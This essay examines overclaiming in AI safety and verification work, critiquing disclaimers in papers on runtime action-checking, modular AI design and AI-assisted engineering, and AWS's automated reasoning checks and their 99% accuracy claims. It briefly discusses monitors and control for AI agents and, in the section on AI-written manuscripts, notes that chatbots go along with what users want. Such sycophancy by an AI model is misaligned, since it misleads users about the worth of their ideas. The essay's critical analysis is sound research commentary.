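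A paper can overclaim even when its proof is flawless, and correcting the overclaim means changing the sentence that describes the proof. This differs from a mathematical error, such as the false theorem in the early preprint on prover-estimator debate, which required a correction to the mathematics.

Overclaiming also differs from ambition and from forecasting. Someone who says "we want to design a lock that nobody can pick" is stating a goal, and needs evidence only when they say they have designed one. "By 2035 most new software will come with a proof" is a forecast, which may be wrong but becomes an overclaim only if someone presents it as the consequence of a theorem that doesn't imply it. An overclaim can turn out to be true. A manufacturer who calls an untested brake reliable has overclaimed even if the brake never fails.

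### A test for disclaimers

A useful disclaimer does three things:

- It names a condition that the result depends on.
- It says what follows if the condition fails.
- It says how people can check the condition, or who should check it.

For Jackson's lift, an engineer might write: "The car stops within a quarter inch of the floor if it travels 8 inches after the motor switches off. If the brake wears, the car will stop too high, so a mechanic should measure the distance every month." This statement meets all three criteria. "This analysis does not guarantee the safety of all lifts" meets none of them, because it is true of every analysis of a lift and so can't help a reader decide anything.

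A disclaimer can be short. *LeanGuard* (2026) describes a program that checks whether an AI agent's proposed action follows a policy, with guarantees "relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs". This phrase gives two conditions, and a reader can then ask who wrote the specification and why the inputs are trusted. The seL4 proof came with a longer list of assumptions that served the same purpose.

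### Disclaimers in recent papers

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes simulating how an AI system's policy would turn out in many possible futures. The system may use the policy only if the estimated chance of breaking a rule and the average loss in the worst cases are both below limits an institution has set. Duffey writes that the method does not claim to "solve alignment, eliminate emergent risk, or replace interpretability". This disclaimer is honest but too general to help anyone decide whether to trust a particular estimate.

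Another of Duffey's disclaimers is much more useful. It makes every result conditional on the simulator, the modelled links between the system and its surroundings, the assumed range of human values, and the institution's limits.

One of Duffey's examples shows why the simulator matters. An operation lasts 20 steps, and at each step there is a 2% chance that conditions turn bad and stay bad. A cautious policy gains 1 point per step in good conditions and loses 2 per step in bad ones. It breaks the rule if its total is −40 or lower. That happens only if conditions turn bad at the first step, so the risk is 2%. If the institution's limit is 3%, the policy passes. But if the true chance of conditions turning bad is 4% per step, the risk is also 4% and the policy should have failed.

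Duffey writes that when the simulator is wrong, people should read the results as "bounds under stated assumptions". But if the 2% assumption is false, the estimate doesn't bound the real risk, which in this case is twice as high. Duffey's advice on checking is better. It says developers should test whether the simulator reproduces known failures and report how the results change when they vary its main settings. Varying the 2% would have shown how much the estimate depended on it.

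Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, explains more clearly what follows if a condition fails. SARC is a design for checking an AI agent's actions against declared rules while the agent runs. Besanson writes that it is not a safety guarantee, because it stops forbidden actions only to the extent that the rules describe them correctly. If a rule misses a kind of harm, auditors will be checking the system against "the wrong specification".

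Besanson also tested this in a simulated purchasing task. With exact rules, the agent never broke a hard constraint. When Besanson added errors to the rules and to their enforcement, the remaining violations appeared to grow with those errors. The disclaimer is weaker on who should check the rules, since Besanson leaves it to institutions to judge whether they match a regulator's intentions.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes building an AI system from modules that compete for computing resources, so that a module that misbehaves loses some of its share. For example, if one module helped make up an answer, the module that stores knowledge would detect the conflict with its records, and the first module would get fewer resources.

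Chai lists four things the proposal does not promise. One is to settle which values the system should serve, which almost no framework in the field promises. Another is that the competition will settle into a state people want. This second disclaimer is much more informative because Chai describes how the competition could go wrong. All the modules might produce bland answers that commit to nothing, because those are the easiest to produce.

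Chai also explains what to monitor, such as whether the module that enforces rules has lost nearly all its resources. But a system that gives only bland answers might keep a normal balance between its modules. Chai recommends comparing the balance with the system's performance as well, but this would reveal the problem only if the performance measure penalised bland answers.

Elsewhere in the paper, Chai calls the approach "a more robust guarantee than behavioral prohibition". No theorem in the paper supports the word "guarantee", which is also hard to reconcile with the disclaimer about competition. A careful reader will believe the disclaimer, but someone who reads only the promises will miss it.

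### Conditions for each guarantee

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, does better by attaching conditions to each guarantee instead of collecting disclaimers at the end. Tan divides an engineering project into units of work and assigns each unit one of five arrangements. (One of them, human judgement, has two versions, and the table shows the one in which AI writes a draft.)

| Arrangement | What it guarantees | Main conditions | What it does not show |
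|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Every accepted output satisfies the formal rule | The checker is sound | That the rule captures the real requirement |
| Statistical check | Errors among accepted outputs are below a stated rate, at a stated confidence | The test data resemble real use, and the AI model hasn't changed | That any one output is correct |
| Human judgement | An authorised person accepted the output | The person has the authority and records the decision | That the person was right |
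| Established tool | AI output doesn't replace the tool's output | The tool has evidence behind it and engineers use it within its limits | That the engineering model suits the problem |
| No AI | No AI output contributed to the result | Someone keeps a record that auditors can check | That the result is correct |

Tan labels the evidence for each condition as a proof, data, a recorded decision by someone with authority, or engineering evidence such as tests and reviews. Until every condition has suitable evidence, nobody may claim a guarantee, and people do that unit of work without AI. These disclaimers pass the whole test because they give the condition, the consequence and the kind of check.

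In Tan's trial, one of these conditions changed a decision. The project was a structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI model wrote a program that defined the part's shape, and it passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked good, but Tan had required evidence that a finer calculation grid would give much the same stresses, and the evidence was insufficient. The stress criteria were therefore referred to engineering judgement instead of being counted as passed.

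Tan also works out when someone may claim that an AI-assisted process is at least as good as the one it replaces, for work that recurs often enough to have error rates. A check accepts some of the AI's outputs, and the rest of the jobs go to a fallback. If the fallback does as well on those jobs as the old process would have, then

gain ≥ P × (q − η − γ)

The gain is the increase in the probability of meeting the real requirement, and P is the fraction of jobs on which the check accepts the AI's output. Among those jobs, q is the error rate the old process would have had, η is the fraction of outputs that break the formal rule, and γ is the fraction that satisfy the rule but not the requirement.

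Suppose P is 80%, q is 5%, η is 1% and γ is 2%. The gain is then at least 1.6 percentage points. If the old process has a 10% error rate over all jobs, someone might use that figure for q and claim a gain of at least 5.6 points. This would be an overclaim, because the check accepts mostly easier jobs, on which the old process made fewer mistakes. If q were 5% but γ were 6%, the formula would no longer rule out that the new process is worse.

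### Titles and the word "provable"

Even a careful paper can have a title that claims more than its theorems prove. Tan's title begins with "Dependable", but the guarantees cover single units of work, and the abstract does not claim that the whole workflow is dependable. If each of the 17 units independently had a 99% chance of being right, all of them would be right only about 84% of the time. Tan's title is a mild case because the abstract corrects the impression. Tegmark and Omohundro's "the only path to controllable AGI" overclaims more, and several papers on impossibility have titles that overstate what cannot be done.

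Authors also overclaim when they call something "provable" or "provably safe" without naming the property they have proved. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Automated Reasoning checks, a tool that compares an AI model's answers with a company's written policies. The AWS announcement *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "provable assurance through mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". It mentions invented facts, policy violations and ambiguous answers but doesn't state which of these the tool proves absent.

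Amazon's researchers have described how the tool works. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* in November 2025, and a later version is by An, Bayless and colleagues. Language models translate the company's policy into formal rules M, and experts can review and correct these. Language models also translate each answer into premises P and a conclusion C. A separate program called a solver then tests whether

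M, P ⊨ C

which means that C is true in every case that M and P allow. Only then does the tool report the answer as valid.

In one example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 fee for it. Visitors can pay part of the price with credits, which cost 60 cents for each dollar of value, but using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to whatever they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit, and a chatbot says no.

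She would pay $35.75 without credits and only about $35.34 if she used $15 worth of credits. The chatbot's answer seems right if she uses no credits, but the solver found the case with credits and did not accept the answer. Two of Anthropic's Claude models, given the same question, wrongly classified the answer as valid.

Only the solver's part of this is a real proof, and the translations it relies on can be wrong. If a language model wrongly recorded the visitor as a child, the solver's proof would not apply to the actual visitor. AWS explains the limits well in its technical documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* A result of "valid" covers only what the policy's variables capture. For example, the tool might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether the note is fake.

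The documentation also describes how customers can check the conditions. They can read a report on how closely the formal rules match the original document and test the translations with sample questions. The documentation therefore passes the test for disclaimers, and a customer who reads it will know much more about the guarantee than one who reads only the announcement.

### What 99% measures

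A percentage means little unless readers know what it measures and how it was tested. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) repeats the figure from its title without naming a dataset or describing a test. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes the figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses", which sounds like recall, the fraction of correct answers that the tool recognises. "Up to" weakens the claim further because it allows any lower figure.

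An and colleagues report a figure above 99%, but for something they call soundness. They define soundness as 1 minus the fraction of all decisions in which the tool wrongly reports a statement as valid. These are the results on one of their datasets, when all three language models had to agree on the translation:

| | Tool reported "valid" | Tool did not |
|---|---|---|
| Statement was valid | 169 | 962 |
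| Statement was not valid | 10 | 548 |

Out of 1,689 decisions, 10 were wrong approvals, so soundness was 99.4%. A tool that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. This tool recognised only 169 of the 1,131 valid statements, a recall of 14.9%, and classified 42.4% of all statements correctly. Of its 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about 5.6%.

An and colleagues have good reasons to care most about wrong approvals. If a chatbot wrongly tells airline customers they will get a refund, the airline may have to pay, while a missed approval may only mean someone has to check the answer. They define the measure and report the low recall next to it, so the paper doesn't overclaim on this point. The announcements are the problem, because nobody can tell from them whether the 99% is soundness or some other measure, or whether it comes from this dataset or another.

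A later text, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the 99% to "unambiguous translations". If 300 of a company's 1,000 answers had ambiguous translations, the figure would apply only to the other 700. Some customers often get ambiguous translations, since AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) offers a remedy to those who "frequently encounter ambiguous translation results". Yet the Sydney announcement, from the same month, repeats the 99% without this condition.

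### Values from five axioms

The most ambitious overclaim is the claim to have derived a complete set of values from premises that nobody can deny. In April 2026, someone posted online a 568-step derivation from five axioms and described the result as a complete specification for AI. The axioms are roughly that something exists, that each thing is what it is, that consciousness exists, that nothing can both be and not be in the same respect, and that things act according to their nature. The conclusions include the values of integrity, truthfulness and property, and the claim that an AI with maximum capability and maximum misalignment is "structurally impossible".

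One step of the argument introduces values by defining value as whatever sustains an entity's functional identity. A woman who knowingly gives her life to save her child exists, is conscious, acts according to her nature, and need not be contradicting herself. All five axioms are true in her case, but she values something above her own survival. The axioms therefore can't imply that survival is the standard of value, and the derivation needs another premise, which people can reasonably deny.

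The safety conclusion has a similar gap. The central theorem is that an entity must be coherent to persist. Even if this is true, an AI could be coherent and still pursue a goal that harms people. The conclusion follows only if coherence includes not harming others, and the axioms don't establish that.

The number of steps is not a sign of strength either. If each of the 568 steps independently had a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be about 57%.

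The post usefully identifies the steps most open to attack, asks readers to attack them, and admits that nobody has yet turned its conclusions into constraints a computer could apply. It also disclaims having solved alignment "in the engineering sense", but it lists six of the problem's seven parts as resolved or dissolved. One could defend the more modest claim that an agent has reason to follow certain norms if it values its own coherence and survival.

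### Manuscripts written with AI

Since 2025, online forums have also had to deal with people who use chatbots to write manuscripts that claim to solve alignment. LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, adopted a policy on writing with AI in March 2025. The policy tells people not to include information they haven't verified or don't understand.

In July 2025, Justis Mills published *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* on the same forum, partly for people who believe that they and a chatbot have discovered a new alignment framework. He warns that chatbots tend to go along with what users seem to want, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence that an idea is good. That September, a researcher writing as eggsyntax gave similar advice about scientific breakthroughs in general, and suggested asking a different model for criticism in a fresh conversation.

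This is sensible advice, but the use of AI alone is not a reason to reject a result. AI agents wrote the proofs for lean-zip and for the open-source libraries, and those results are useful. A formal proof alone is not a reason to accept a result either, since Aristotle produced many valid proofs of the wrong theorem. Whoever wrote the manuscript, a reader still has to check exactly which statement it proves and whether that statement supports the announcement.

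### Underclaiming and ambitious goals

Researchers trying to resist hype can end up understating what AI systems can do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the language model researcher Samuel Bowman argued that they often made misleading or false statements about the limits of the best systems, for example by citing failures of older systems as if the newest ones still had them. He thought this would make researchers less credible when they warned about real harms, and leave people less prepared for the effects of more capable AI.

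The same can happen with formal guarantees. The work on seL4 and libsignal shows that proofs can tell us something about real software, so saying that they can't is an underclaim. A developer who believed it might skip verifying the code that protects people's messages. A very broad disclaimer, such as a warning that a result "may not apply in practice", can also discourage readers from using the result even where its conditions hold.

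There is also a good case for ambitious goals, which can give researchers a shared problem and show them which parts are missing. When Hoare called programming an exact science in 1969, nobody could have verified a whole operating-system kernel in practice. Doing so took another 40 years, and researchers might not have tried if the field had aimed only at what was already possible. OpenAI's goal of a full safety case for training is similarly useful because the company can compare its present documents with that goal and see what they lack.

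This justifies stating ambitious goals, but not describing them as results. The bet about a lock that nobody can pick is a good example, because it sets a demanding goal and defines what would count as failure and when. Authors who fear that a modest abstract will go unnoticed can put the goal in the first sentence and the theorem in the second.

### One claim rewritten

In 2025, AWS wrote that its tool "delivers up to 99% verification accuracy, providing provable assurance in detecting AI hallucinations". With the figures from An and colleagues and the limits from AWS's own documentation, an accurate version might read:

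> In a test on 1,689 statements, our tool approved 10 that did not follow from the policy and 169 of the 1,131 that did. When it approves a statement, it has proved that a formal translation of the statement follows from a formal version of your policy. If either translation is wrong, the approval may be wrong. The tool also does not check anything that the formal policy leaves out. Before you rely on it, we recommend having someone who knows the policy review the formal rules and testing the tool on questions that your own customers ask.
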